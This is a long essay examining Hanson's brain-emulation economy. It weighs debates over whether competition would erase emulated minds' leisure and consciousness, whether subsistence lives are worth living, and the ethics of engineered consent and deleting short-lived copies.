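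Some people might even agree to this. One participant in *Superintelligence 18* thought employers could find ems who, if the alternative was starvation, would accept extensive changes to their minds in return for little more than a promise that they wouldn't be left in abject pain.

Alexander sees almost no interesting difference between an economy of such ems and one with no people in it. He isn't sure what it would mean for them to be conscious, since they wouldn't be doing anything interesting with their consciousness. But a mind with a narrow experience is still conscious, and if the employer used the reward switch generously, these ems might feel wonderful all day. Alexander partly admits this when he says that liberal wireheading would make their world a weak version of one converted entirely into pleasure. The tweaks he describes lead less directly to the Disneyland without children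 than to Bostrom's joyless economy, although these ems might not be joyless.

### An economy without customers

Alexander places the em economy on a spectrum from our own world to an "ascended economy" that serves nobody. He takes the idea from Nick Land, a British philosopher whom The Awl's *The Darkness Before the Right* identifies as a leading figure in neoreaction, an anti-democratic movement. Alexander thinks Land doesn't consider this future a dystopia, but warns that he may be misinterpreting him.

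Alexander begins with a company that makes batteries for electric cars. Its inventor wants to improve the world, its workers want to support their families, its chief executive wants a yacht, and its customer is a mother driving her child to soccer practice. The company then replaces the inventor with an algorithm, the workers with robots and the chief executive with business software. Later its shareholders are banks that exist to increase their own value, and its batteries go into trucks that carry raw materials to other automated firms. If every company did the same, the economy could keep growing, and even colonise other planets, though none of it would be for anyone's benefit.

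Many readers questioned this, and in the Slate Star Codex post *Ascended Economy?* Alexander tried to work out how it could happen. A firm that turned steel into mining robots could trade forever with a firm that used mining robots to dig up steel, but nobody has a reason to set up such a loop. The first companies must sell to humans, the next ones sell to those companies, and so on. Every company should therefore serve some human want, however indirectly. He concluded that humans could drop out of the economy only by accident, for instance if a hundred layers of companies separated a mine from any consumer and each layer slightly misjudged what the next one wanted.

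Small errors could add up in this way. If 99% of each layer's work served the layer it sold to, about 37% of the work a hundred layers away would still serve humans. At 95%, less than 1% would. These figures are invented, though, and a company that wasted most of its output would normally lose business to one that didn't.

A more basic difficulty concerns Alexander's claim that an economy gains efficiency each time it eliminates humans. This may be true of workers and managers, because they cost money, but customers bring money in, so a firm gains nothing by eliminating them. People would have to lose their wealth before the ascended economy could arrive, perhaps through theft or because machines earned better returns. Alexander doesn't predict the ascended economy, because he expects superintelligence to emerge from a laboratory before such an economy could develop.

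An economy with no human customers would still benefit its em workers if they were conscious and enjoyed themselves.

### Hanson's case for keeping human traits

Hanson replies that many of these changes would be bad for business, because the traits Alexander expects to disappear are useful at work. He doesn't claim that employers would be unable to make the changes.

Workers who take breaks reliably get more done, and the gain doesn't seem to depend much on how motivated they are. Hanson therefore treats rest as a deeply entrenched part of productivity, which suggests that a motivation drug couldn't replace it. A wandering mind can also notice hidden problems. Workers who do only their immediate tasks often lose out to colleagues who also build relationships and attend to office politics. Love and sex can help people form and keep those relationships.

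Hanson also used Alexander as an example, since he had a demanding full-time job and still found time to write long, careful essays. Hanson doubted that Alexander would get substantially more done if he took drugs to forget about sex and stop his mind from wandering. He thought many copies of Alexander, pretty much as he was, would be in demand in an em economy. Hanson added that most of the people we admire today are workaholics, so he couldn't believe that most of us would find no value in ems who were just as devoted to their work.

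This last point misses some of what Alexander was worried about. A workaholic surgeon can still fall in love, or decide to quit and take up gardening, but the workers Alexander described couldn't want to do either. Hanson's reply also leaves out the reward switch, the most disturbing of the tweaks and the one to which the usefulness of ordinary human traits seems least relevant.

His point about breaks is sound but may not save much leisure, because a rested em can be copied. In an example from Alexander's review, an employer gives an em one vacation, saves a copy of the refreshed mind, and starts every later working day from that copy. Each worker remembers a recent holiday and works like someone who has just had one, but the employer has to provide the holiday only once. Breaks would still be essential to productivity, but ems could spend almost no time on them.

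Something similar might happen to wandering attention, which is valuable to a researcher or manager who can follow up whatever they notice, but less useful to a spur with an hour to check some figures. With a tweak that can be switched on and off, an employer could let an em daydream while it planned a project, then focus the spurs that carried it out.

Competition might also select against office politics. A worker who cultivates influential colleagues may get promoted without making the firm more productive, and an owner deciding whom to copy might prefer someone who just did the work. Friendships within a team are more likely to survive, because they help the team cooperate and Hanson expects firms to copy whole teams.

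Hanson's reply therefore works best for ems who run for years and do work that requires judgment. Spurs would probably spend little time on anything but work, and he expects them to make up most of the em population. But a spur would still have a whole human mind unless someone tweaked it, so it could make a joke during its hour and would remember the people it loved.

### How long would that last?

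Hanson claims only that thoughtless workers wouldn't be the most productive in the early em era, and says he isn't offering "any long term assurances". His book assumes that nobody can edit ems beyond "a limited set of tweaks". This rules out Bostrom's outsourcers, because somebody would have to take their minds apart and reconnect them. It doesn't rule out Alexander's stimulants, which need little more understanding than psychiatrists have now, so Hanson has to rely on his argument that they wouldn't be profitable.

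If stripped-down ems had to spread by gradually outgrowing everyone else, an era of a year or two might be too short for them to take over. Suppose one em in a thousand has no interest in leisure, and the ratio of these ems to others grows by 10% each month. After two years, they would be only about 1% of the population, and they would need six years to reach half.

Employers could move much faster, because they could replace a whole workforce as soon as they found a better em to copy. A commenter on Hanson's reply pointed out that if researchers modified an em to do the same work with 10% less computing, companies would still want it even if the researchers charged 5% of its wages. The em lawyer who costs $100 a year to run and brings in $106 would then cost $90. After paying the researchers $5.30, the owner would make about $10.70 instead of $6. Fast em researchers could look for many such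 improvements within a calendar year, so the early period might not last long.

Nintil's *slaying alexanders moloch*, a response to another of Alexander's essays on destructive competition, argues that he is too pessimistic because he seems to assume that everyone is completely selfish. It suggests that niceness could still triumph if people were 95% selfish. If that means spending 5% of one's income on principle, the em lawyer could just about afford the $5.30 at a wage of $106, but couldn't afford 5% at a wage of $101. Competition leaves little room for even small sacrifices when margins are this thin. Bostrom adds that if even a few people were willing to give up leisure entirely, their copies would dominate.

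Hanson doesn't expect present human nature to last. In his Overcoming Bias post *This is the Dream Time*, he predicts that our distant descendants will redesign their minds and bodies, live near subsistence, and behave in ways better adapted to their world than our behaviour is to ours. He says they will be "basically happy", though he doesn't explain why in that post. In *On Evolved Values*, on the same blog, he allows that maximising reproduction may, under some conditions, also promote other things we want. He thinks such conditions may be hard to maintain for long and might drift towards supporting different values. His view of the distant future is therefore much closer to Bostrom's than his exchange with Alexander suggests, although that future troubles him less.

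### Would minds still come in human sizes?

Bostrom's outsourcing scenario also depends on minds being more efficient when they buy their abilities separately than when they keep them together. He admits this could be false. A mathematics module might have to fit a particular language module, and both might have to fit the same executive module. Standard parts would then work badly, and the most efficient unit might be about as large and as varied as a human mind.

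Economists have studied a similar question about when firms should hire contractors, and Bostrom cites Ronald Coase's 1937 paper as the classic work on it. A company could buy every task from outside contractors, but it would have to find them, explain what it wanted and check the results. It does a job itself when all this would cost more than the contractor saves. An em might face the same choice. Suppose a fifth of an em lawyer's $100 running cost goes on putting thoughts into words, and a specialised module could do that for $5. Outsourcing would then save money only if getting the lawyer's thoughts to the module in a usable form cost less than $15. It might for a routine letter, but much of the thinking behind a subtle argument may consist of finding the words, so there might be no finished thought to send.

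Bostrom argues against relying on this because human minds took their present form under limits that ems wouldn't have. A brain can't copy one of its parts into another skull, and people can share their thoughts only through slow channels such as speech. Software could copy modules at will and pass huge amounts of information between them. Even if our abilities work best together in a brain, they may not in a data centre. He sees no compelling reason to be confident either way, which seems fair.

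But an em could outsource its arithmetic and its prose style and still be someone who wanted things and enjoyed them, just as using calculators hasn't made people less conscious. The person would be lost only if the em also outsourced whatever made it conscious, and the new arrangement of modules lacked consciousness too. Bostrom gives a reason to expect more and more outsourcing, but he doesn't identify the step at which the person would disappear.

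### Could showing off save art and play?

People and other animals have long spent effort on things with no obvious practical use, even when life was hard. The usual explanation is that the effort serves as a signal that is hard to fake. Only a healthy peacock can grow and carry an enormous tail, so the tail is a reliable sign of health, and peahens have evolved to find it attractive. Music, humour and dancing may likewise signal qualities that are hard to observe directly. If ems also had qualities to signal, competition might preserve these activities. Bostrom also considers whether consciousness could survive as a signal.

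He gives three reasons for doubt. First, many displays in nature exist to attract mates, but ems would reproduce by copying. Second, direct inspection of minds could replace display, since an honest em could pass an inspection without spending years learning the violin. Third, a display needn't be worth having. The Kwakiutl, a people of the Pacific Northwest, held ceremonies in which rival chiefs publicly destroyed large amounts of their own wealth. Future minds might keep showing off in ways we would find just as pointless, or as harmful as gang violence.

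Hanson's ideas strengthen these doubts. An em in a large copy clan has little need to signal its ability, because an employer can look up how thousands of its copies have performed. Hanson also argues in *This is the Dream Time*, on Overcoming Bias, that humans evolved to put more effort into signalling when times are good, because allies and reputation are among the few investments that last into bad times. If he is right, ems on subsistence pay would signal less than we do.

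Some art might survive for more practical reasons, such as preparing ems for work. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom imagines that an employer would typically play an em stirring music and a rousing speech, save it in that state, and start each working day with short-lived copies of it. A few performances could serve millions of copies, so there would be far fewer musicians than listeners, and the listeners might never hear anything new.

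### Does useful thinking require consciousness?

Competition could remove consciousness only if ems had it to begin with and other kinds of mind could do the same work without it. Philosophers and scientists disagree about both conditions. The table shows what four well-known positions would imply.

| What consciousness depends on | Would a faithful em be conscious? | Could competition remove it? |
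|---|---|---|
| The way a mind processes information, whatever it is made of (functionalism) | Yes | Yes, if a more efficient mind processed information in a sufficiently different way |
| A shared "workspace" that makes information available to many parts of the mind at once (global workspace theory) | Probably | Only if efficient minds could do without such a workspace |
| The physical pattern of cause and effect in the hardware (integrated information theory) | Probably not on an ordinary computer | There would be little or nothing to remove |
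| Biological processes in a living brain | No | There would be nothing to remove |

If either of the last two positions is correct, an economy run by ems would be a Disneyland without children from its first day, except for any biological humans left to enjoy it. This is partly why Caplan has doubts about the book. Bostrom disagrees, holding that whether a mind runs on neurons or on silicon makes no fundamental moral difference.

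Of the four theories, global workspace theory perhaps offers the most hope that consciousness would survive outsourcing. Thousands of modules from different suppliers would need to share information and settle on a single plan, and a workspace might be an efficient way to do this. But they might instead pass messages along fixed routes, as the departments of a large company often do, and never bring all the information together in one place.

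Evolution provides some evidence that consciousness is useful, since it would be surprising if something so elaborate did nothing. However, it may be useful only for getting good results from neurons, just as eyes are useful only where there is light. It could also be a by-product of some other ability, and would then last as long as that ability did. People with blindsight, who have damage to the visual part of the brain, can often point to objects they say they can't see, though much less well than people with normal sight. This is evidence that some useful perception can happen without awareness, but not that all of a lawyer's work could be done without it.

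If consciousness faded as ems outsourced more of their thinking, there might be no sign of it in the market, because customers would still pay for the same contracts and repairs. Asking the ems wouldn't settle it either, because an em that had hired a language module to speak for it could describe its feelings as fluently as before.

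## Is a life at subsistence worth living?

Suppose that ems are conscious, still have recognisably human minds, and earn little more than the cost of their hardware because of competition. An em's life is worth living if it is better for the em than no life at all. Philosophers such as Derek Parfit and John Broome deny that existing can be better for someone than never existing, but we can still ask whether a life is good for the person living it, which is close enough for judging ems. Hanson thinks most em lives would be worth living, partly because he thinks most poor human lives have been.

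### Hanson's defence of poor lives

Hanson once asked on his blog why so many rich people are horrified by a vast future of poor people. He agreed in the comments that it would be better if today's poor were rich, but he couldn't see why it would be better if they had never existed. He wrote that poor people suffer compared with the rich, but not compared with never existing, because on average their lives are good overall.

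One commenter answered that rich people are horrified because they know what poverty is like now. Thousands of people starve every day, and the poor are the most exposed to disease and disaster. That probably explains the horror, but ems wouldn't starve or fall ill. Another commenter's objection applies more easily to ems. Hanson had pointed out that few people in the past would rather have been dead. The commenter thought he should have asked how many would rather never have been born, if they knew their siblings would have been better off without them. This is a stricter standard, because someone who is already alive may carry on out of love for their family or fear of dying, and neither is a reason to start such a life.

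Hanson also observes that poor cultures have almost never complained that their ancestors did too little for them (quoted in Econlib, 2013). This is weak evidence that their lives were worth living. People who have never seen a rich society may not think to blame their ancestors for its absence, and they could have no complaint about their ancestors without being glad to be alive.

Bostrom had compared ems to slaves. In *Superintelligence 18*, Hanson replied that low pay is very different from slavery. He argued that most people throughout history have been poor, but that the typical poor person didn't live like a slave. In his view, ems would be poor only in the sense that they would have to work long hours to survive, and they wouldn't suffer the hunger and sickness that go with human poverty.

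Another participant asked what the difference was, since poor people also have to work for others, often at jobs they hate, just to get enough to live on. Hanson said that most poor people in history weren't employees. That is true, but it makes the past a worse guide to ems, because a peasant household could largely decide for itself what to do each day, while most ems would have an employer and some might have an owner.

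### Cheap scenery, expensive leisure

Caplan argued in Econlib (2009) that if people accept vivid virtual goods as substitutes for real ones, everyone could preside over a simulated utopia, no matter how scarce physical resources became.

Ems would be ideal customers for this, but they couldn't afford to stay in their utopias for long. Most of an em's cost of living is the cost of running its own mind, so an hour in a virtual palace would cost about as much as an hour at a virtual desk, even though the palace itself would cost almost nothing.

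A participant in *Superintelligence 18* wondered whether very good leisure could make up for unpleasant work. He doubted that it could for ordinary humans, because people would work only so long for even a really good two-week holiday. An em might work 12 hours a day and have four waking hours of leisure. If each hour of work is slightly unpleasant, each hour of leisure has to be at least three times as pleasant as the work is unpleasant, or the day is bad overall.

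Spurs make it much harder for leisure to make up for unpleasant work. The copies of Hanson's plumber worked 2,000 hours a day between them and had about 14 hours of leisure. To compensate, each hour of leisure would have to be about 143 times as pleasant as an hour of plumbing was unpleasant, and no leisure is that good. If spurs do most of the work, the work itself has to be at least tolerable, however luxurious their virtual surroundings.

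Even if wages were low, employers would still pay for rest that made ems more productive. An em's subsistence therefore includes any comforts that raise its productivity enough to cover their cost, but not those that only please the em, unless they are nearly free.

### Four tests that can disagree

There are at least four ways to tell whether a life is worth living. We could add up how good and bad it feels from hour to hour and see whether the total is positive. We could also ask whether the person wants to go on living, whether they approve of their life as a whole after careful thought, or whether they would want somebody else to live the same life. For an em, the last question is a practical decision about making a copy.

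A person can want to go on living and still see no reason to create another life like theirs. One example is a 56-year-old translator who joined an online discussion of Hanson's scenario. They found their work boring, and loved their husband and cat. They couldn't tell whether the good in their life had outweighed the bad, partly because they remembered embarrassments much better than successes. They didn't want to die, and had a holiday to look forward to. But if someone had proposed creating another copy of them to live the same 56 years, they would have asked why on earth anyone would want to do that.

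So the translator's life passes the second test and fails the fourth, and even the translator couldn't say whether it passes the other two. Someone else in the discussion knew several people whose lives would also pass the second test, because they stayed alive to make the world better even though they thought their own lives weren't worth living.

Philosophers disagree about how much weight the first test should have. William MacAskill argues in *What We Owe the Future* that adding a person to the world is good in itself if that person is "sufficiently happy". Genealogies of Modernity's *The (Newest) Population Problem* objects that this view oversimplifies human life, because it implies that a life is worth living only if its pleasure outweighs its suffering.

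If meaning can also make a life good, poor people's lives may be better than their moods suggest. Miessler (2013), in *The Poor Have More Meaning in Their Lives*, reports a finding that people in wealthy nations tend to be more satisfied, while people in poorer nations report more meaning. This fits Hanson's tentative guess that ems would have more meaning than we do but not more happiness. Miessler thinks the poor live in a bubble of meaning and ignorance that education would burst. If he is right, an em's approval of its life might depend on knowing little about other ways to live. But ems would know a lot about them, because the first ems would remember being human.

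The copying test looks well suited to ems, because an em deciding whether to make a copy knows better than anyone what the copy's life will be like. But the test works only if the em cares what happens to the copy. A participant in *Superintelligence 18* pointed out that egoists who don't identify with their copies might agree to be copied without any assurances about how the copies would be treated.

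Even someone who cares might choose badly. In a passage quoted on Econlib, Hanson describes research finding that people expect to choose money over sleep, leisure and time with friends, and a useful internship over an interesting one, even though they expect these choices to make them less happy. An ambitious em could likewise put ambition ahead of happiness and make a million copies.

### Armstrong's unhappy uploads

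Stuart Armstrong, a mathematician who worked with Bostrom at the Future of Humanity Institute, used a thought experiment to distinguish wanting to live from being happy. He imagined uploads who love life and desperately want to keep living, but are unhappy. In his scenario, uploads who don't much want to live, or who hold out for better pay, leave few copies, so the economy fills up with those who desperately want to live and will work for subsistence.

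These uploads also die in enormous numbers. At subsistence they have no savings, so any upload that becomes slightly obsolete, or whose job pays a little less than expected, can't pay for its hardware. A recession would affect them much as a bad harvest affects poor farmers. Suppose, for illustration, that one upload in ten is erased each month and replaced by a copy of a luckier one. The population never falls, but after a year 72% of the original uploads have been erased, even though they all wanted to live.

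Hanson replied that Armstrong seemed to think the typical animal, and the typical human in history, had a life not worth living. If so, Armstrong would have to see people like himself as rare exceptions, and might wonder whether his existence justified all the suffering his ancestors went through to produce him. Hanson also said that frequent "death", in a broad sense, needn't mean that individuals often feel terror, because terror depends on psychology and on how people think about death.

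Armstrong answered that he would have preferred his ancestors' lives to be better rather than more numerous. He denied that he merely wanted a future full of people like him, and said he would eagerly accept a world without mathematicians, men or any copy of himself if that avoided the Malthusian scenario. Another answer in the discussion was that a moral theory doesn't have to determine whether past people should have existed, as long as its guidance about the future is consistent.

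That last answer concedes too much, since it is hard to trust a theory about future poor people that doesn't cover past ones. Armstrong doesn't need it. He stipulates that his uploads are unhappy, so he can condemn their lives while believing that most medieval peasants were fairly happy. Hanson's reply gives a reason to doubt that real ems would resemble Armstrong's uploads, but it doesn't show that loving life is enough to make a life good.

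When somebody in this discussion pressed Hanson to compare his scenario with life now, he said that adding trillions of ems with lives worth living to the billions of humans who would exist anyway "sounds good to me". He was assuming that the ems' lives would be worth living, which Armstrong's thought experiment puts in doubt.

### What can an em's word tell us?

Asking ems whether their lives are worth living would not reliably tell us, because the em economy selects for a particular answer. If minds that want to exist get copied and other minds don't, almost every em will want to exist, whether or not its life goes well. Hanson predicted this in 1994, writing in the abstract of his essay on uploads that most would come to value life "even when life is hard or short".

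Suppose we initially think a certain kind of life is equally likely to be good or bad for those who live it. If 90% of people with good lives say they want to go on living, and only 20% of people with bad lives do, then hearing one of them say so raises the probability that their life is good to 82%. Now suppose employers copy only people who are keen to live, so that 99% of ems with good lives and 95% of ems with bad lives say they want to go on living. Hearing an em say so then raises the probability to only 51%.

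This is also a problem for Hanson's argument from history. Evolution gave humans a strong wish to survive, because those who lacked it left fewer descendants. If selection makes an em's love of life poor evidence that its life is worth living, it also weakens the evidence from a peasant's struggle to survive a famine.

However, nobody in Hanson's world knows how to write a new desire into a mind, so employers can only select from people who already exist. People who are miserable for years are more likely than others to lose their wish to live, so selecting people who are keen to exist should yield mostly people who enjoy existing. I think this is the best answer available to Hanson, and it means that my 95% is probably too high for the early em era. The answer would get weaker as mind tweaks improved. It would also fail if the most productive people included a few who were wretched but carried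 on regardless, because copying could turn those few into billions.

We could also look for evidence less directly shaped by selection. The first ems would remember their human lives, so they could say whether they felt better or worse than before, and an enthusiast's report that life had got worse would be informative. Retired ems no longer compete for jobs, so if they kept paying to stay alive when they could painlessly stop, that would be better evidence than a job applicant's cheerfulness. The number of copies would be evidence only if ems chose for themselves whether to copy, since owners could make many copies of someone who had never wanted any.

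On some theories of well-being, a life goes well to the extent that people get what they want, wherever their desires came from. An em who wants above all to live and work would then be doing well as long as it lives and works. Armstrong's uploads would be doing well until they were erased. Most people who find his example disturbing will take this as a reason to reject such theories.

### How satisfied are very poor people?

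Studies of people now living in poverty give Hanson limited support. Our World in Data's *What do poor people think about poverty?* (2017) concludes from survey data that people in poverty don't share the romantic idea that those with very little enjoy their lives as much as richer people do.

But people can be less satisfied than the rich without being dissatisfied. Robert Biswas-Diener and Ed Diener, in *Making the Best of a Bad Situation* (2001), interviewed 83 slum dwellers, sex workers and homeless people in Calcutta. Their overall satisfaction with life averaged 1.93 on a scale from 1 to 3, just below neutral. When asked about particular parts of life, such as family and friends, they gave positive answers on average. The homeless were the least satisfied.

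Eric Galbraith and colleagues found much higher scores in *High Life Satisfaction Reported among Small-Scale Societies with Limited Incomes* (2024), a survey of 2,966 people in 19 Indigenous and local communities around the world, most of which had very low cash incomes. Average life satisfaction was 6.8 out of 10, comparable to that of wealthy countries. Many of these people farm, fish or herd for themselves, so they own more than their cash incomes suggest. They also control their own time, which ems would not.

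Scores like these are easy to over-interpret. *Are The Amish Unhappy?*, a post on Alexander's blog, starts from a report that put the Amish, a traditional Christian group in America, at 4.4 for life satisfaction, just above neutral. In a study of more than 13,000 college students in 31 nations, only the Kenyans scored lower, at 4.0. Yet Alexander had also read that the average Amish person was as happy as a billionaire. If researchers can get such different results for one well-known community, a modest score for ems would do little to settle whether their lives were worth living.

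People may also hide how they feel. *What Was Happiness for Industrial Workers?* (2023), a review of a history by Jamie Bronstein, describes British working-class memoirists who could seem happy when they were depressed or even desperate. One woman wrote that nobody was more cheerful than she was in merry company. Ems would have a stronger motive to pretend, since a gloomy em might not be copied.

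*Is Kiryas Joel an Unhappy Place?* examines whether the claim that countless future lives near subsistence will be happy holds for Kiryas Joel, a very poor village in New York State. Most residents are Hasidic Jews with large families. They have little money per person, but they have clean water and modern medicine, so their poverty resembles an em's more than a Calcutta pavement dweller's does. But they also have food stamps and a close religious community, and no employer would erase them for falling behind at work.

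### Did our ancestors live at subsistence?

Hanson's historical argument also assumes that most past humans were poor in roughly the way ems would be. Historians disagree about whether they were. Gregory Clark argues in *A Farewell to Alms* (2007) that nearly all societies before 1800 were Malthusian, and that the average person in 1800 was no better off than the average person in the Stone Age.

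*Fireside Friday, September 19, 2025 (On the Use and Abuse of Malthus)* takes the opposite view, arguing that farmers as a whole hadn't reached a limit because world population never stopped growing for long after farming began, although population did press on resources in particular regions. Farming reached Britain only about 6,500 years ago, and large parts of the American Great Plains were grazing land until the last 150 years, so farming societies had less time to fill up than we tend to imagine. If this is right, many of the poor people Hanson has in mind were living somewhat above subsistence, and their attachment to life is weaker evidence about an economy that has reached subsistence.

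Even in a Malthusian society, people needn't be on the edge of starvation. Population stops growing when deaths match births, and this can happen at quite different standards of living. Clark cites infanticide in China and Polynesia and bad sanitation in England, which kept the population down and left more for the survivors. An income above the bare minimum could therefore be a sign that many children were dying.

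Deaths among ems wouldn't raise wages for the survivors, because a firm could replace the dead the same day.

Whichever historians are right, peasants and slum dwellers are a poor guide to how ems would feel. Caplan points out in Econlib (2016) that Hanson keeps predicting ems' behaviour from that of typical humans, while also saying that employers will copy only a tiny, hand-picked group of humans. Poor people today are also often hungry or ill, which makes their lives worse than an em's, but they usually have children, neighbours and some say over their own time, which many ems might not. We don't know how these differences would balance out. The closest human comparison may be highly paid professionals who love working 80 hours a week, although they can resign.

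## Is it wrong to create willing servants or to end short-lived copies?

A professional who loves working 80 hours a week can still resign. An employer might choose an em because it would never resign, and might erase it at the end of the day. Many people would object to both practices even if every em were happy and glad to be alive, so predicting how ems will feel can't settle whether the practices are wrong.

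### Bostrom's voluntary slaves

Under the heading "Voluntary slavery, casual death" in *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argues that it would hardly matter whether the law treated digital workers as slaves or as free employees, because at subsistence neither would have anything left to spend. Even if regulation gave free workers more than subsistence, he argues, investors could copy the most compliant workers, perhaps with some changes to their minds, until they had workers who would choose to give any surplus back. If a minimum wage raised the em lawyer's pay from $106 to $300, she would have full legal rights but would choose to give the extra $194 to her owner.

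Participants in *Superintelligence 18* disagreed about how likely this is. One called selecting for such generosity fanciful, because workers near subsistence have little to donate and employers would only need people willing to make copies that would earn low wages. Another argued that evolution has given human brains powerful defences against working purely for someone else's benefit, and that ems would inherit them. A third replied that the employer might be the em's own copy clan, which would make the sacrifice much like helping a relative.

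### When does low pay become bondage?

Hanson told the reading group that most poor people haven't lived like slaves, but in that reply he didn't explain how to distinguish low pay from bondage. His 2016 review of research on slavery is more useful here, because he treats control over a person's pain, actions and income as three separate rights. On a plantation, the owner held all three. Many domestic and skilled slaves kept some of their earnings and decided how to do their work, and Hanson says free people often sell much the same rights to an employer for a short time. He thinks the main difference is how easily the worker can change jobs.

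By this standard, low pay can lead to bondage but isn't bondage in itself. An em with no savings has to pay for its hardware from the moment it quits, so it may have to accept whatever the next employer offers. Hanson points out that such an em could run more slowly and remain free. That helps only if the em controls its own file, because an em whose employer owns the file can't leave.

Spurs make it even harder to distinguish a job from slavery. In *Abolish Human Rentals*, Ellerman quotes the economist Paul Samuelson's remark that a man may not sell himself and "must rent himself at a wage." Ellerman thinks renting people is also wrong, but most people accept the distinction between selling and renting oneself because an employee still has a life outside work. A copy that exists for only one eight-hour shift doesn't, so renting itself out for that shift means selling its whole life.

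### Why Hanson expects little slavery

Hanson's main reasons are the ones he gave against motivating ems by fear: coercion hurts motivation in complex jobs, and near-subsistence wages leave an owner little to take. He told Gizmodo that higher wages historically tempted slavers. One commenter on his review added that when free and slave labour cost nearly the same, even a slight customer preference for free labour would be enough for it to prevail. Owning the em lawyer would gain somebody at most $6 on $106 of work, so the advantage would vanish if her clients would pay 6% more for a free lawyer.

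Hanson also points out that slaves have usually been a minority. He estimates that they made up about 10% of the Roman Empire's population and make up 0.3% of the world's today. He gives 10% for the American South too, but the share there was about a third in 1860. Most slaves were captured in war, and he expects war to remain rare in the em era. The first ems would be scans of successful volunteers and would live in a world that forbids slavery.

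Hanson admits that attitudes could change, and that copying makes a small lapse dangerous, because if the law allowed slavery and someone enslaved even one productive em, its copies could fill every job for which slavery was more efficient. He added a section called "Slavery" to the 2018 paperback after this exchange with Caplan.

Caplan argues that modern slaves would earn their owners much more than they would have earned as free workers, because a free worker can threaten to quit. This argument is persuasive for a surgeon today, but much less so for an em, whose employer could replace it with an identical copy the same afternoon. If threatening to quit gives an em no bargaining power, an owner gains nothing by preventing it from quitting.

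Hanson therefore has a fairly good case against mass coercive slavery, but not much of one against Bostrom's kind. If motivation matters as much as Hanson says, the best worker is one who wants to do whatever the job requires, and the same competition that makes coercion unprofitable would favour willing servants. Matt Cederholm, a commenter on Caplan's reply, asked why employers wouldn't copy people who enjoy servitude, and thought this would solve the moral problem. Mark Bahner answered that slavery means *involuntary* servitude, so by definition nobody can enjoy it. Someone could accept that definition and still think the arrangement wrong.

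### Consent from a mind chosen to consent

We usually respect consent for two reasons. It is evidence that the arrangement suits the person consenting, since they know their own life best. People also have authority over their own lives, which is why we let them take jobs we think are bad for them.

If employers choose ems who will agree, the ems' consent is weaker evidence that the arrangement is good for them, for the same reason that an em's love of life is weak evidence that its life is good. But choosing them this way doesn't obviously make their consent less valid. A monastery admits only people willing to obey, and we don't consider a monk's vows worthless. If employers copied a man who had always enjoyed serving others, his copies' wishes would have formed in the ordinary way, and the copies could refuse if they changed their minds.

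Changing a mind so that it will agree is different, because the employer then in effect supplies the consent it asks for. If a lawyer's owner had altered her to find refusal unthinkable, she would agree to anything, so her agreement would show only that the alteration had worked. The original's permission wouldn't help much either, since the original wouldn't have to live with the result.

The philosopher Steve Petersen disagrees. In *The Ethics of Robot Servitude* (2007), he argues that it could be permissible to build intelligent robots that want to do our laundry. None of us chose our deepest desires, which come from evolution and upbringing, but we still consider them our own. He doesn't see why a desire should count for less because an engineer put it there.

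Petersen is right that a desire's origin alone can't discredit it. But parents who bring up a child to love music don't usually make her unable to give it up. Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza argued in 2020 that designers of artificial minds should give any being with human-level moral status a proper sense of its own worth and the freedom to reconsider its values. An em copied from an ordinary human would already have that freedom. It would be wrong to remove that freedom, or to make sure the em had nowhere to go if it used it.

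An owner might reply that the em has no complaint, because it would never have existed without the job. Gregory Kavka tested this reply in *The Paradox of Future Individuals* (1982) by imagining a couple who hadn't planned to have a child but accept $50,000 to produce one as a slave for a rich man, and spend the money on a yacht. The child has a life worth living and would not otherwise have been born, so it is hard to say that the parents made anyone worse off. Almost everyone still thinks they did wrong. Kavka argues that this is because they treated the creation of a person merely as a means to something else.

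The explanation may be too broad, since farmers have long had children partly to get help on the farm. But the example shows that giving someone a life worth living doesn't entitle you to treat them however you like. A firm that creates an em to employ it might be no worse than the farmer, but if it then refused to let the em leave, it would be much closer to Kavka's couple.

Much would therefore depend on what owners can do to ems, even if they behave kindly. According to Gizmodo, Anders Sandberg has warned that emulations could lack privacy and could be copied, edited or instantly erased. Even a contented em with a generous owner would be safe only until the owner changed his mind or sold the business. Chomanski (2022) argues in *Sims and Vulnerability* that worries like this are more about how to design institutions than about how individuals should behave. That might mean giving ems a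 legal right to control their own files and banning edits that remove their ability to refuse.

### A copy that works for eight hours

Suppose an em bookkeeper makes a copy of herself at nine in the morning. The copy audits accounts until five, when the firm erases it. The original spends the day in meetings and carries on with her life.

Bostrom calls this "casual death", and according to the reading group's summary of his chapter, switching off such a copy is in a sense killing a person. Hanson compares the copy to a party guest who has taken a drug and won't remember the evening. In a talk on the book, he sets aside the question of whether a copy "is me or somebody else". Alexander says the truth hardly matters, since the ems who volunteer for such work will be the ones who don't mind. That is a good reason for a forecaster to ignore the question, but someone judging whether the em world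 would be good can't ignore it, because so many copies would be ended. Hanson's plumber, who sends out a thousand copies a day and keeps one, would end about 365,000 a year. If there were even a 1% chance that ending a copy is as bad as an ordinary death, that would be equivalent to more than 3,600 expected deaths a year.

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit gives a real example close to Hanson's party. Some sleeping pills leave you awake for an hour, but the next day you can't remember anything you thought or felt in the second half of it. During that half hour, you can still remember your past, and few people who take such a pill believe that they are about to die.

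The comparison leaves out one difference, though. The person who wakes up tomorrow has the same brain as the person who took the pill, and lived through the forgotten half hour. The bookkeeper's original was in meetings all day and never saw the accounts, so she has nothing to forget. Whether this matters depends on what makes someone the same person over time.

**Psychological continuity.** On this view, a later person is the same as an earlier one if overlapping chains of memory, intention and character connect them. This is less reassuring about copies than people often expect. At one minute past nine, both bookkeepers are continuous with the em who woke up that morning, but they can't both be identical to her, since they aren't identical to each other. Robert Nozick's solution is that she is whichever of them continues her most closely. If that is the original, the copy is a new person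 who lives for eight hours and remembers a childhood that happened to somebody else. David Lewis's solution is that there were two people all along, who shared a single life until nine o'clock. In both cases somebody's life ends at five, though almost everything in that person's mind continues in the original.

**Bodily or process continuity.** An em has no body, so the nearest equivalent is a particular program running without interruption on particular hardware. The copy started as a new process at nine, and erasing it ends that process for good, so on this view the deletion is a death. But the original would also have died if the firm had paused her overnight and restarted her on another machine, and so would every human who had a destructive scan. The Oxford Uehiro Centre post *Would You Survive Brain Twinning?* describes a patient who uploads his mind and whose body is then buried, and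 asks whether he has survived. Someone who says no should worry about the destructive scans that created the first ems at least as much as about the deletion of spurs.

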